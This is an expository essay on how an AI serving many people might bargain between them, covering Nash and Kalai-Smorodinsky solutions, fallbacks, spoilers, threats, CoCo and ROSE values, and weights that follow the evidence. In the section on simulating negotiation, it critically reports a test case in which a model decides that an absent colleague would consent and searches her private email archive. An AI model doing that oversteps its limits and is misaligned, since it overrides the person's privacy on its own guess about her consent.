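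In the earlier two-day example, a day of the AI's time was worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Ben on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. If each of them owns half of the AI's time on both days, and utility is proportional to time, each gets 2 by keeping these halves. If Ann instead swaps her half of Tuesday for Ben's half of Monday, each gets 3, the same as under a single Nash bargain covering both days. To agree to the swap, each only has to know which day they value more.

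Markets and Nash's rule agree more generally when everyone starts with equal money, each person's utility is proportional to the amounts they buy, and prices adjust until everything sells. Ann buys the best goods she can for her budget, so goods costing half her budget would give her at most half her present utility, and goods costing twice her budget would give her at most twice. Any other division of the same goods has the same total cost. So if we divide each person's utility under that division by their present utility, the average ratio is at most 1. The product of the ratios is then also at most 1, so the market already maximises the product of utilities, as Nash's rule does when the fallback is receiving nothing.

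Giving everyone equal money is also fair by a test that doesn't require comparing their utilities. Nobody would rather have what someone else bought, because they could have bought it themselves.

But somebody first has to decide how to divide the budgets. If Ann has four times as much money as Ben, she buys all of Monday and a fifth of Tuesday, which gives her 3.2 and leaves him 2.4. The market then maximises Ann's utility to the fourth power times Ben's, so a larger budget has the same effect as counting for more under Nash's rule. Equal budgets are a natural starting point, but they seem unfair if Ben is disabled and has to spend half of his on care that Ann doesn't need. An AI that served people according to their current wealth would accept a division that reflects inheritance and luck.

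### Caring about other people's shares

Many people care about what happens in other people's lives. Suppose Ann and Ben each get a utility of 1 from their private worlds, and each world also contains something that raises its owner's utility by 0.1 but lowers the other person's by 0.3. If neither interferes with the other, each ends up with 0.8. If both give these things up, each gets 1. Kosoy expects a good bargain to include exchanges like this, so the separate worlds would be a starting point for negotiation.

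But if preferences about other people's lives count, then the majority's disgust at how a minority lives also counts. Kosoy has suggested a two-stage bargain that initially discounts these preferences. How much to discount them is a moral question that dividing the world into shares doesn't settle.

Private worlds may also contain cruelty. Ben might want to torment a copy of an enemy, or to dominate people the AI creates for that purpose. Kosoy would not let anyone simulate a living person without that person's consent. But a bargain might not produce this rule if millions of people wanted to punish the same individual and hardly anyone else objected. The people the AI creates inside a private world have even less protection, since they take no part in the division and depend on existing people to care about them. Kosoy accepts that this could be bad, but prefers it to a future controlled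 by an AI that doesn't care about human values at all.

A utilitarian may think the result is little better than losing everything. Suppose an AI could produce 1,000 units of well-being from a share used only for that purpose, but a typical share produces 1 unit because its owner wants other things. If one owner in a hundred devotes their share to well-being, the average is about 11 units per share, or 1.1 per cent of what was possible. These figures are invented, but anyone with a demanding and unpopular goal faces the same problem. Trade would help, because other owners might cheaply sell resources that add little to their own lives. Those owners do not share the utilitarian's goal, however, and would not regard the missing 989 units as a loss.

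### Agreeing on norms for each role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the aim of aligning one powerful AI with humanity's combined preferences. It proposes many AI systems, each following norms that suit its role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on. People who could never agree on a ranking of all possible outcomes might easily agree that a translation system should translate accurately.

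Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' case against combining preferences starts with the individual. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and some of these values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be ranked on a common scale. Ann may be unable to say whether she prefers a better career or a closer friendship, or what gamble would be exactly as good as either. She then violates the condition that a person can compare any two gambles, so she has no utility function for an AI to add to other people's or multiply by them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational people need not meet such conditions.

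They see further problems when an AI serves many people. The combined preferences may be a poor guide to people's welfare or to what is morally acceptable. Finding the option that best satisfies them is computationally intractable, and people have an incentive to misreport what they want. Current training methods also treat a judgement about one norm as an overall preference, but an annotator who marks a response as more polite does not necessarily prefer it.

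The alternative they defend is contractualism, the view that the right principles are those people would agree to under suitable conditions. It is most convincing for narrow roles. An AI that has to choose between plans X, Y and Z needs a norm for resolving conflicts, such as "take turns", "maximise the sum" or "maximise the product". Ann and Ben may disagree about the norm as much as about the plans. Agreement on a norm may still be easier, because it covers many decisions and someone who loses one of them can expect to win another.

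### Simulating the negotiation

People can't meet to negotiate every decision an AI makes. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the AI should estimate what they would agree to, and put only as much effort into the estimate as the case deserves. It could simulate a negotiation, reuse the result of an earlier one, or ask people to negotiate. The negotiation might concern a single case, the weight given to each person's welfare, or a general rule. Following an established rule, such as not reading other people's files, takes the least effort.

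In their formal version, the AI chooses the method *m* that maximises the expected value of

Δ*u*₁(*x*ₘ) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement that the method leads to, Δ*u*ᵢ is person *i*'s gain over not cooperating, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The product is Nash's, so this version of contractualism brings back a common objective, though the AI usually only approximates it. It also brings back the problem of scale. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 10, the product becomes ten times as large but the cost stays the same, so the AI will consider a more expensive method worthwhile even though nobody's preferences have changed.

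Levine and colleagues tested the idea with the language models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They developed their instructions on 130 cases, then tested the models on 240 new cases about AI agents. In 120 of these, breaking a rule would do little harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In one, an AI can save a team's $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security only by retrieving a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is travelling and can't be reached. In the other 120, breaking the rule would do much more harm and benefit only the rule-breaker.

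All the methods did almost perfectly when the rule gave the right answer. When breaking the rule would benefit everyone, models told to follow rules were often wrong, while models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that first chose between the two methods fell in between on effort and accuracy. The benefit of letting the model choose was clearest for o4-mini, the smallest of the four models.

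These results show that the models can follow a procedure, but are weak evidence that the procedure finds what people would agree to. Levine and colleagues set the correct answers themselves, in favour of breaking the rule in all of the first 120 cases and against it in all the rest. For simulated bargaining, they instructed the models to look for mutual benefit and to treat the result as the moral answer. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 concluded that she would consent because she, too, would benefit from the project. The real Chloe might care more about her privacy than about the bonus, and the AI will have searched her archive before anyone can ask her.

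### Competing AI providers

Ann and Ben could also each use their own AI. Each AI would then have only one user, but the company providing it might have its own aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition can protect a user even if no provider shares her goals. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities, with no negative weights and possibly plus a constant, matches the user's utility to within a small error ε, whatever she does and whatever the facts turn out to be. Geometrically, her utility function must lie in or near the convex hull of theirs, the region that such averages fill.

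Their example is a doctor who wants the best treatment for her patients and can consult AI models from rival drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each one's utility is the patient's health, plus a bonus if she prescribes its drug or minus the same amount if she prescribes the other's. Both companies are biased, but averaging their utilities cancels the biases and leaves only the patient's health.

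In the simplest version of the game, the companies release their models, and the doctor tests them and uses the one that helps her most. Collina and colleagues prove that in any Nash equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. To see why, suppose ε is zero but she does worse than with a perfectly aligned model. Either company could get her to use its model by releasing a perfectly aligned one. In equilibrium neither would gain by doing so, so both must like the present outcome at least as much as the one such a model would produce. The average of their utilities must then be at least as high too. But that average is the doctor's utility, which we assumed was lower. When the average matches her utility only to within ε, each side of the comparison can be off by ε, so the bound is 2ε.

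The proof assumes that the companies have the same information and commit to a model before the doctor chooses. It also assumes that she can judge how useful each model is and will make the best use of the one she picks. The market has to reach an equilibrium, which may be hard even to compute. Competition also doesn't remove a bias that all providers share. If they all want people to spend more time talking to AI, no average of their utilities will match the utility of a user who wants a quick answer.

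Several experiments tested whether suitable averages exist. Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, then repeated this with 100 reworded prompts that stood for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than that of the best single one. When the target was people's average film ratings, the error was about 75 per cent lower. An unweighted average of the AIs' film ratings did worse than the best single AI, so the weights matter. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers in opinion surveys more closely than any single model did. These tests measured average error, whereas ε is the largest error in any situation. Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets with up to six providers, in which the user always did at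 least as well as the theorem predicts.

### Personalised and anonymous models

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different goals. It compares personalised models, which a provider can adapt to each user, with anonymous ones, which treat everyone alike.

A version of their counterexample shows the difference. Ann and Ben each want to buy from one of 20 suppliers, only one of which is reliable. Each buyer gets 1 for choosing the reliable supplier, 0 for any other and 0.1 for buying nothing. Two AI providers know which supplier is reliable. The first gets 1/3 if Ann chooses correctly and 2/3 if Ben buys nothing, and the second has the opposite preferences.

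If the models are anonymous, both providers revealing nothing is an equilibrium. Ann and Ben then buy nothing, because a random guess is worth only 0.05. Each provider gets 2/3, and would get only 1/3 if it revealed the answer to both users. With personalised models, the first provider can gain by telling only Ann, and the second by telling only Ben. Both users then learn the answer, but both providers end up worse off than if neither had revealed anything.

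| | Ann | Ben | Each provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous models that reveal nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| Personalised models | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

For personalised models, Collina and colleagues prove that every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model that has all the providers' combined knowledge. The proof requires only some of the providers to have a utility that is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user. Each user's utility must be close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern her, with no negative weights. The guarantee still holds when a new user arrives whose interests don't fit this condition.

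The guarantee needs a stronger condition when the models are anonymous. Each provider it relies on must have a utility close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, so that the provider has little to gain from harming any of them. In addition, either one model must be best for every user, such as one that reveals everything the provider knows, or one more round of conversation must make little difference. Even then, adding a single user can destroy the guarantee for everyone else. In survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers, the stronger condition fitted about 30 to 40 per cent worse than the weaker one.

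All these theorems assume that a user's utility depends only on her own action and the facts. That is reasonable for advice, since telling Ann which supplier is reliable takes nothing away from Ben. The assumption fails if the supplier has only one item left, because two perfectly loyal AIs will both try to get it. It also fails if Ann and Ben have to agree on X, Y or Z, because Ann's AI will argue for X and Ben's for Y. Ann and Ben are then bargaining again through their AIs, and what each can get depends on what happens if the AIs fail to agree.

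## What happens without agreement: fallback outcomes, threats and spoilers

When AIs bargain on people's behalf, the consequences of failing to agree could range from lost time to war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early human-level AIs might make incompatible demands in high-stakes negotiations, because intelligence doesn't guarantee skill at bargaining. The outcome of a failed negotiation matters even if everyone expects to agree, because bargaining solutions measure each person's gain relative to that outcome.

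Suppose Ann has a weaker AI of her own and could secure a utility of 0.4 without Ben, who would still get 0. Nash's rule now maximises (0.9*q* − 0.4) × (1 − 0.8*q*), where *q* is the chance of choosing plan Z rather than plan Y. The best *q* is about 0.85, which gives Ann 0.7625 and Ben about 0.32. With a fallback of 0 for both, they got 0.5625 and 0.5. Ann's weaker AI reduces Ben's utility by more than a third, even though she never uses it.

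| Fallback for Ann and Ben | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5625 and 0.5 | 0.529 and 0.529 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.7625 and 0.322 | 0.728 and 0.353 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (coin toss between X and Y) | 0.531 and 0.528 | 0.531 and 0.528 |
| −9 and −9 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.529 and 0.529 |
| −9 and −1 | 0 and 1 | 0.184 and 0.837 |

If the fallback is a coin toss, only the last few hundredths of utility are left to bargain over. The bottom two rows show fallbacks that both people dread. When both would fall to −9, the choice of plan changes each person's gain by only about a tenth. For such small percentage changes, maximizing the product of the gains is nearly the same as maximizing their sum, so Nash's rule picks Z and Ben loses the protection it usually gives him. When Ann would fall to −9 and Ben only to −1, Ann gets the worse deal because she has more to fear from failure. Moving from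 X to Y doubles Ben's gain and reduces hers by a tenth, so the AI carries out Y.

### Candidates for the fallback

One option is to set the fallback at whatever would really happen if the talks failed. A commenter on Diffractor's post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* argues that people will then be glad to use the procedure, because the deal improves on their actual alternative. But nobody observes the outcome of a conflict that people avoided, so the commenter suggests estimating it from negotiations that did fail. A realistic fallback also favours whoever already has power. If Ann owns the AI and would carry out X without Ben's consent, the fallback is (1, 0), which is already on the frontier, so Ben gets nothing.

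Kosoy once suggested using a world in which everyone is dead as the fallback, on the assumption that people who fail to build an AI that serves them will end up with one that kills them. This guarantees everyone an outcome they consider at least as good as death. That guarantee offers little to someone whom millions of people want to hurt, and Kosoy accepts that Nash's rule might leave such a person only slightly better off than dead. She expects the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to do better, because it raises the smallest fraction of their best possible gain that anyone receives, unless some people's best outcomes are enormously better than others'. The assumption behind the fallback may also be wrong. If the company that built the AI would keep it when no agreement is reached, its owners have no reason to bargain as though they would die.

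Another possible fallback outcome is a world in which no humans exist. Nobody has to imagine being killed, but one person who prefers that world can block every deal.

Game theorists often use the maximin as the baseline, which is the most a person can guarantee herself whatever everyone else does. For Ann, this means a world in which everyone else is trying to make her life as bad as possible. One of Kosoy's readers defended it, arguing that almost any deal improves on it and that people who accept such a low baseline will be open to more compromises. Kosoy finds it an unhealthy place to start. Few people could survive alone even if the others only ignored them, and a life that everyone else was working to ruin could be far worse than not existing. The maximin would also put most of humanity in the situation shown in the bottom rows of the table, where whoever is easiest to hurt gets the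 least.

The AI could also draw one person at random and do whatever that person likes best. For Ann and Ben this is the coin toss between X and Y. This method treats people equally and needs no common scale of utility, but if someone in the group wants everyone dead, the fallback includes a small chance that everyone dies. The result also depends on how the AI breaks ties. A selfish person may not care whether strangers live, so the tie-breaking rule could decide whether all of them live or none do.

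An equal split of resources avoids this lottery, and in the two-day example it gave Ann and Ben a good starting point for trade. It doesn't work when the AI has to carry out a single plan, because a plan like X can't be divided. Someone may also use their share to harm their neighbours, and people who would do better if talks really broke down have little reason to accept an equal split.

### Spoilers

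Suppose a third person, Dan, cares only about Ann getting as little as possible. In the original example, the fallback leaves Ann with 0, which is the best outcome for Dan. Any deal that helps Ann makes him worse off than no deal, so no bargain can give her anything. Dan is a spoiler, meaning his preferences are so opposed to someone else's that no Pareto improvement over the fallback can help that person. If he also resents every gain for Ben, no deal is possible.

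The problem arises only under rules that need everyone's consent. A weighted sum of utilities gives nobody a veto. If each person's utility is scaled from 0 to 1, someone who hated the existence of *n* others equally would reduce the value of each of those lives by only 1/*n*.

An AI that served everyone on Earth would almost certainly have some spoilers among its users. Some people, for example, conclude after careful thought that it would be better if nobody existed, because then nobody would suffer. One of Kosoy's critics expects unusual moral views like this to be more common among highly intelligent people, who can reason their way further from what they were taught, so a competence test wouldn't exclude people who hold them.

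Kosoy first proposed filtering out such outliers, but it is hard to say who they are, because removing Ann would make a deal possible just as removing Dan would. Most of us would blame Dan, because his preference is about Ann's life and hers is about her own, but the bargaining theory doesn't contain that moral judgement. A rule against people who are too willing to see the talks fail could exclude altruists who think that some futures would contain so much suffering that extinction would be better. Kosoy would accept excluding those who would choose extinction over every realistic future, and she thinks there are few of them. Whoever writes the filter could also use it against people whose politics they dislike.

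### A fallback built from smaller groups

Kosoy later proposed a fallback that limits a spoiler's power without excluding anyone. If the group has only one member, the AI does what is best for that person. For a larger group *P*, the AI imagines removing each member *j* in turn and works out what it would do for the others in a world where *j* doesn't exist. Person *i*'s fallback is the lowest utility she would get in any of these cases:

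*d*ᵢ = min over *j* in *P* of *u*ᵢ(outcome for *P* without *j*)

The AI then applies Nash's rule from this fallback. Person *i*'s utility is usually lowest in the world where she is missing. Kosoy takes the minimum over everyone to make sure that the AI can match everybody's fallback at once. The outcome for any one of the smaller groups does this, because it gives each person at least the lowest utility on her list.

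To see how this handles a spoiler, suppose *n* selfish people each get utility 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't. The spoiler's utility is minus the number of them who exist.

Take *n* = 1, with Ann as the selfish person. Without the spoiler, the AI makes sure that Ann exists, so she gets 1 and the spoiler gets −1. Without Ann, both get 0. If Ann exists with probability *p*, her gain over her lowest payoff of 0 is *p*, and the spoiler's gain over its lowest payoff of −1 is −*p* − (−1), or 1 − *p*. The product of these gains, *p*(1 − *p*), is largest at *p* = 1/2.

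With *n* selfish people, the spoiler's worst case is again the world without him, where all *n* exist and he gets −*n*. Each selfish person's worst case is the world without her, where she gets 0. If each exists with probability *p*, the spoiler's gain is *n* − *np*, and the AI maximises

*pⁿ* × *n*(1 − *p*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *n*(1 − *p*) = *p*, so *p* = *n*/(*n* + 1). Each selfish person exists with probability 2/3 when there are two of them, and 0.99 when there are 99. Under the empty-world fallback, the same spoiler would have prevented all of them from existing.

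The expected number of people lost is *n*/(*n* + 1), always less than one. Nash's rule fixes each person's chance of existing but not how those chances are connected, so the AI could either leave out one person at random most of the time or take a 1 in *n* + 1 risk that nobody exists. Selfish people and the spoiler are indifferent between these options, though almost anyone else would find the second far worse.

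People who care about each other do better against a spoiler than selfish people do. Suppose there are two altruists, who both want as many of the two as possible to exist. Suppose also that "removing" someone means ignoring their preferences instead of deleting them, a variant that Kosoy also describes. If the AI counts only the spoiler's preferences, neither altruist exists. If it also counts one altruist's, it maximises *N*(2 − *N*), where *N* is the expected number who exist, and *N* is 1. When it counts everyone's, both altruists have a fallback of 1, so it maximises (*N* − 1)² × (2 − *N*), and *N* rises to 5/3. For two selfish people, the expected number would have been 4/3. In general, with *n* altruists, the spoiler reduces the expected number who exist by *n*/(*n* + 1)!, which is about a thousandth of a life for six altruists.

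The same mathematics works against a person with several enemies. Suppose two people both want Ann not to exist and care about nothing else. If only one of them were present, Ann would exist with probability 1/2, so each enemy's fallback is −1/2. The AI chooses the probability *p* that Ann exists to maximise *p*(1/2 − *p*)², which gives her a 1/6 chance. With three enemies, her chance is 1/24. Kosoy's fallback therefore protects one person from a hostile group much less well than it protects a large group from one hostile person.

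One reader worried about a procedure that treats making people disappear as an acceptable outcome. Kosoy replied that the AI would only consider such outcomes, and would choose one only if enough people had a strong enough preference for it. That may not reassure Ann, given what two or three enemies can do. The procedure could ignore people's preferences instead of imagining worlds without those people, but this can make things worse. An AI that served everyone except Ann might give her a life worse than death if the others hated her. The calculation is also impractical for large groups because it covers every possible subgroup, and a group of 30 people has more than a billion subgroups.

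### Setting aside preferences about other people's lives

Spoilers and hostile majorities get their power from preferences about how other people live. Kosoy's two-stage bargain, which would protect the private worlds described earlier, excludes these "nosy" preferences from the first stage (she calls this "denosing") and counts them in the second.

Let *x*ᵢ be everything person *i* experiences over her life, *x*₋ᵢ everything the others experience, and *y* any facts that people care about but nobody observes. Denosing replaces *i*'s utility function *u*ᵢ with

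(*D*ᵢ*u*ᵢ)(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ, *y*) = max over *x*′ of *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*′, *y*)

This measure rates each outcome as if everyone else's experiences were exactly as *i* would like them to be. Someone who is disgusted by his neighbours' sex lives no longer has any reason to interfere, because by this measure the neighbours always behave as he wishes.

In the first stage, the AI finds a bargain between the denosed utility functions, with everyone dead as the fallback. In the second stage, it works out how much each person would get from that bargain, nosy preferences included, and uses the result as the fallback for a new bargain between the original utility functions.

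In the earlier example of two private worlds, neither person's objection to the other's world counts in the first stage, so both keep what the other dislikes and each really gets 0.8. In the second stage they agree to give up what the other dislikes, and each gets 1. If what Ben gives up were worth 0.5 to him instead of 0.1, Ann would have to offer him something better than her own concession. A spoiler who wants other people to have no experiences can't block the first stage, because denosing removes that wish. He can still refuse every change in the second stage, but then everybody keeps what the first stage gave them.

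Denosing doesn't remove preferences about unobserved facts, and a spoiler could have those too. For outliers, Kosoy suggests a stronger version that also removes these preferences. It can't apply to everyone, because then nothing would guide the AI's choice of *y*, so somebody has to decide who the outliers are.

Another objection concerns copies of people. Suppose Ben wants to experience Ann suffering in such detail that his experience contains a working simulation of her mind. His experiences then determine what a copy of Ann experiences. If the first stage lets him have this, it becomes part of the fallback, and in the second stage Ann can stop it only by offering Ben something he likes more. If the copy counts as a separate person, the AI may give the copy what it wants while assuming that Ben is satisfied. The critic who raised this objection gave the example of someone who wants to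 experience Hitler suffering and instead experiences Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true. Banning such copies may be difficult if people's minds one day merge or contain other minds.

Kosoy thinks that a better operator could treat the running of other users' minds as outside a person's concern. A wish to watch Ann suffer would then count as satisfied by almost any experience. This would rely on a version, which doesn't exist yet, of her mathematical theory of how minds relate to the physical world, and she says she is cautiously optimistic. The critic doubted that it would be enough, because Ben could ask for strong evidence that the person he sees suffering is Ann without mentioning her mind.

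### Threats and the CoCo value

People may be able to change the fallback, which we have so far treated as fixed. Suppose Ben can commit to sabotage that would lower Ann's utility by 0.5 and his own by 0.1 if the talks fail. The fallback moves from (0, 0) to (−0.5, −0.1), and Nash's rule now gives Ann about 0.37 and Ben 0.67, compared with 0.5625 and 0.5 before. Ben gains from the threat even though carrying it out would hurt him too, and he doesn't have to carry it out if they agree. On this part of the frontier, a threat raises Ben's utility if it would lower Ann's fallback utility by more than 1.125 times as much as his own.

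Game theorists have studied such threats since the 1950s. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that several well-known solutions, including one by Nash, agree when there are two players who can pay each other and value outcomes in money. They give a simple formula for the shared answer, which they call the cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value. If *A* and *B* are the two players' payoffs, then

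*A* = (*A* + *B*)/2 + (*A* − *B*)/2

and *B* is the same with a minus sign between the two parts. The first part is a game in which the players share everything equally and so want the same thing. The second is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The CoCo value adds the best result in the shared game to what each player can guarantee in the contest.

In their example, two vendors each choose whether to sell hot dogs at the airport, where customers want 40 a day, or at the beach, where they want 100. If both go to the same place, they split the customers. Let Ann be the vendor who makes $1 per hot dog and Ben the one who makes $2. Their profits, with Ann's first, are:

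| | Ben at the airport | Ben at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at the airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| Ann at the beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The largest total is $240, with Ann at the airport and Ben at the beach, so each gets $120 in the shared game. In the contest, each wants to be as far ahead of the other as possible. Each does best at the beach whatever the other does, which leaves Ann with (50 − 100)/2 = −$25 and Ben with +$25. Adding the two results gives a CoCo value of $95 for Ann and $145 for Ben. To reach it, Ann goes to the airport, Ben goes to the beach, and Ben pays Ann $55.

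Kalai and Kalai prove that only this rule meets a set of conditions that sound reasonable. The players' total payoff is as large as possible, and a player never loses by having more options or more information. A player who gets more than the other in every outcome doesn't end up with less. Adding a fixed sum to one player's payoffs changes that player's result by the same sum and doesn't affect the other's. Redundant options have no effect.

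Now suppose Ben acquires a button that destroys $1,000 of Ann's property at no cost to himself. The best total is still $240, but Ben's lead in the contest grows by $1,000, so $500 of value shifts from Ann to Ben. Ann gets −$405 and Ben gets $645. She has to go to the airport and pay him $445 a day not to press the button. Diffractor objects that a rule like this encourages people to invent worse and worse ways of hurting each other, if only to improve their bargaining position. That would be an alarming incentive for an AI to create, especially since people could ask AIs to help invent them.

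One reader saw no real problem, arguing that we recoil from such threats partly out of empathy, which people's utility functions already include, and partly because talk of threats seems to undo the agreements we already live under. This is somewhat convincing as an account of how rational opponents would bargain, but much less so as a reason to build the rule into an AI that is supposed to be fair to both of them.

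Diffractor blames the condition that more options never hurt. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If Ann's car has no steering wheel, Ben will swerve. If it has one, he can reasonably ask her to swerve half the time, so the extra option makes her worse off. Likewise, we might pay someone forced by bad luck into a harmful course of action, but not someone who chose it in order to be paid. A commenter replied that Ann might decide never to swerve, since that policy would be best for her if Ben gave way, but Ben can decide the same.

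One possible fix is to require a fallback that both players would want to follow if the talks failed. In the hot-dog game, each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so the fallback is $50 for Ann and $100 for Ben. Splitting the $90 gain from cooperation equally gives them $95 and $145, the same as the CoCo value. If pressing the button would cost Ben even a cent, he wouldn't press it after the talks failed, so the button no longer affects the deal. Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium as the fallback, in which the players follow a shared random signal and neither can gain by ignoring it. But most games have many correlated equilibria, and Diffractor knows no principled way to choose one or to extend the idea to many players.

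### One rule behind CoCo, Shapley and Nash

For larger groups, the standard way to divide money is the Shapley value. People join a group one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which her arrival increases what the group can earn. Her Shapley value is the average over all orders. If *v*(*S*) is what group *S* can earn, person *i* gets

the sum, over groups *S* without *i*, of |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

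The fraction is the probability that exactly the people in *S* arrive before *i*. If Ann can earn $50 alone, Ben can earn $100 alone and together they can earn $240, Ann adds $50 when she arrives first and $140 when she arrives second. Her average contribution is again $95.

With more than two people, what a group can get depends on what everyone else does. Diffractor showed that the CoCo value extends naturally to any number of players. The extended version is a Shapley value in which each group's worth is set by an all-out contest between that group and everyone else.

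When people can't compensate each other with money, Diffractor converts their utilities into a common unit. At most points on the Pareto frontier, the slope shows how much utility one person must give up for another to gain a little, which gives the exchange rate between their utilities. The AI converts everyone's utility at these rates, calculates the CoCo value and converts back. If the result is the original point, no transfers are needed, and the point is an equilibrium.

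Nash's lottery for Ann and Ben passes this test. The slope of the frontier at that lottery gives the same units as in Nash's proof, 16/9 for Ann and 2 for Ben, so each person's share is worth 1. The CoCo value splits the total of 2 equally, so no payment is due. If the chance of Z were 80 per cent, Ann would have 1.28 and Ben 0.72, and Ann would owe Ben 0.28. With a fixed fallback, the method always leads to Nash's solution.

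Diffractor later learned that Harsanyi had reached the same equilibria in 1963 from the opposite direction, by extending Nash's solution to games without a fixed fallback. Diffractor then proved that the two definitions match. Harsanyi had also proved, under some technical assumptions, that such equilibria exist. He said that larger groups can have more than one equilibrium, but Diffractor could not find an example in his work. The unified rule is elegant, but it shares the CoCo value's flaw of letting threats affect the outcome, and now every possible coalition threatens everyone else.

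### The ROSE value

Diffractor's own alternative is the ROSE value ("random-order surplus extraction"). With two players and money, a coin decides who moves first. Suppose Ann moves first in the hot-dog game. If she goes to the beach, Ben's best reply is to join her and earn $100. She can instead pay him $20 to go to the airport, which still leaves him with $100 and her with $80. She would keep only $40 by going to the airport herself, so she can insist on $80. Ben does better still by promising that she will end up with $80 if she goes to the airport and leaves him the beach, since they then earn $240 in total and he keeps $160.

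If Ben moves first, he goes to the beach, where Ann's best reply would earn her $50. He pays her $10 to go to the airport instead, so she still gets $50 and he keeps $190. Averaging the two cases gives Ann $65 and Ben $175.

The $1,000 button now makes no difference. If Ben moves first and presses it, Ann's best reply is worth $1,000 less to her, but the total is also $1,000 lower, so he can still extract only $190. Conditional threats help Ben a little, though his gain depends on how much he can take by making the threat, not on how much harm it would do. If he can go to the beach and arrange to destroy Ann's $1,000 unless she goes to the airport, she goes there without being paid and earns $40, and he keeps $200. This threat gains Ben $5 on average, compared with the $500 that the button was worth under the CoCo value.

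The ROSE value can also be used without money. For Ann and Ben's original plans, it selects the lottery that gives Ann 0.5 and Ben about 0.56. Ben's threat of sabotage, which cut Ann's share by a third under Nash's rule, leaves this result unchanged. A worse fallback changes the result only if it changes the most that one person could demand before the other walked away. When Ann can secure 0.4 alone, Ben can no longer demand everything, so her share rises to 0.7.

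Diffractor acknowledges that the proof that no other rule meets the chosen conditions covers only games in which one player acts and the other can only pay. They also acknowledge that without money there may be several ROSE points, each at least as good for both people as letting a coin decide who gets their way, and that there is no proof that larger games always have one. Diffractor has since described a different rule that provably resists conditional threats, but it is unfinished.

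Extending the value to larger groups also took two attempts. Diffractor first treated opposing coalitions as two big players and applied the Shapley value. Suppose a lodger can blow up a shared house and would need $1 to leave it standing. Almost any team that includes him has to bear this cost, so he counts as a burden and ends up nearly $1 worse off than if he blew up the house, which gives him a reason to do it. The final version instead puts individuals in a random order and guarantees each of them at least their maximin.

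A reader objected that the ROSE value would ruin an honest baker. Once Ben has baked a loaf that he can only give to Ann or throw away, she pays him one cent for it under this rule, although the ingredients cost him a dollar. Ben can avoid this by agreeing on a price of $1.01 with Ann before he bakes. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that Ann will want bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she does. That works as long as they both put the chance at 50 per cent. Diffractor says the ROSE value doesn't yet cover games in which the players start from different probabilities.

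## When people disagree about the facts

So far, Ann and Ben have wanted different things but agreed on how likely each outcome is. People also disagree about the facts, such as whether a medicine works or how fast a business will grow. This changes how an AI should serve them, because two people with different beliefs can both expect to gain from the same gamble.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between two people, here called Ann and Ben. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ann is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Ben is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. If the robot gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Ben when it is green, each of them expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both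 prefer this to an even split, which gives each of them 20.

An AI that maximises a sum with fixed weights can't do this. If Ann's weight is *r* and Ben's is 1 − *r*, giving Ann the whole cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Ben scores 30(1 − *r*). None of these scores depends on the colour. The robot splits the cake if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to the person with the larger weight. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one person would still never get more than half. So under any fixed weights, at least one of them can expect no more than 20. Giving the robot its own beliefs about the colour doesn't help, because it has seen the cake by the time it chooses.

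### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch proved what an AI must do instead. Here a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person, judged by that person's own beliefs, without being worse for someone else, judged by theirs. An AI with such a policy has to judge each person's prospects by that person's beliefs. It also has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the AI has since observed. After observing *o*, it chooses the action *x* that maximises

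*w*ₐ × *P*ₐ(*o*) × *E*ₐ[*u*ₐ | *o*, *x*] + *w*ᵦ × *P*ᵦ(*o*) × *E*ᵦ[*u*ᵦ | *o*, *x*]

Here *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the starting weights, and *P*ₐ(*o*) is the probability Ann gave in advance to the AI's observations, given the actions it took. *E*ₐ is the utility Ann expects after taking those observations into account. Ben's terms are defined the same way.

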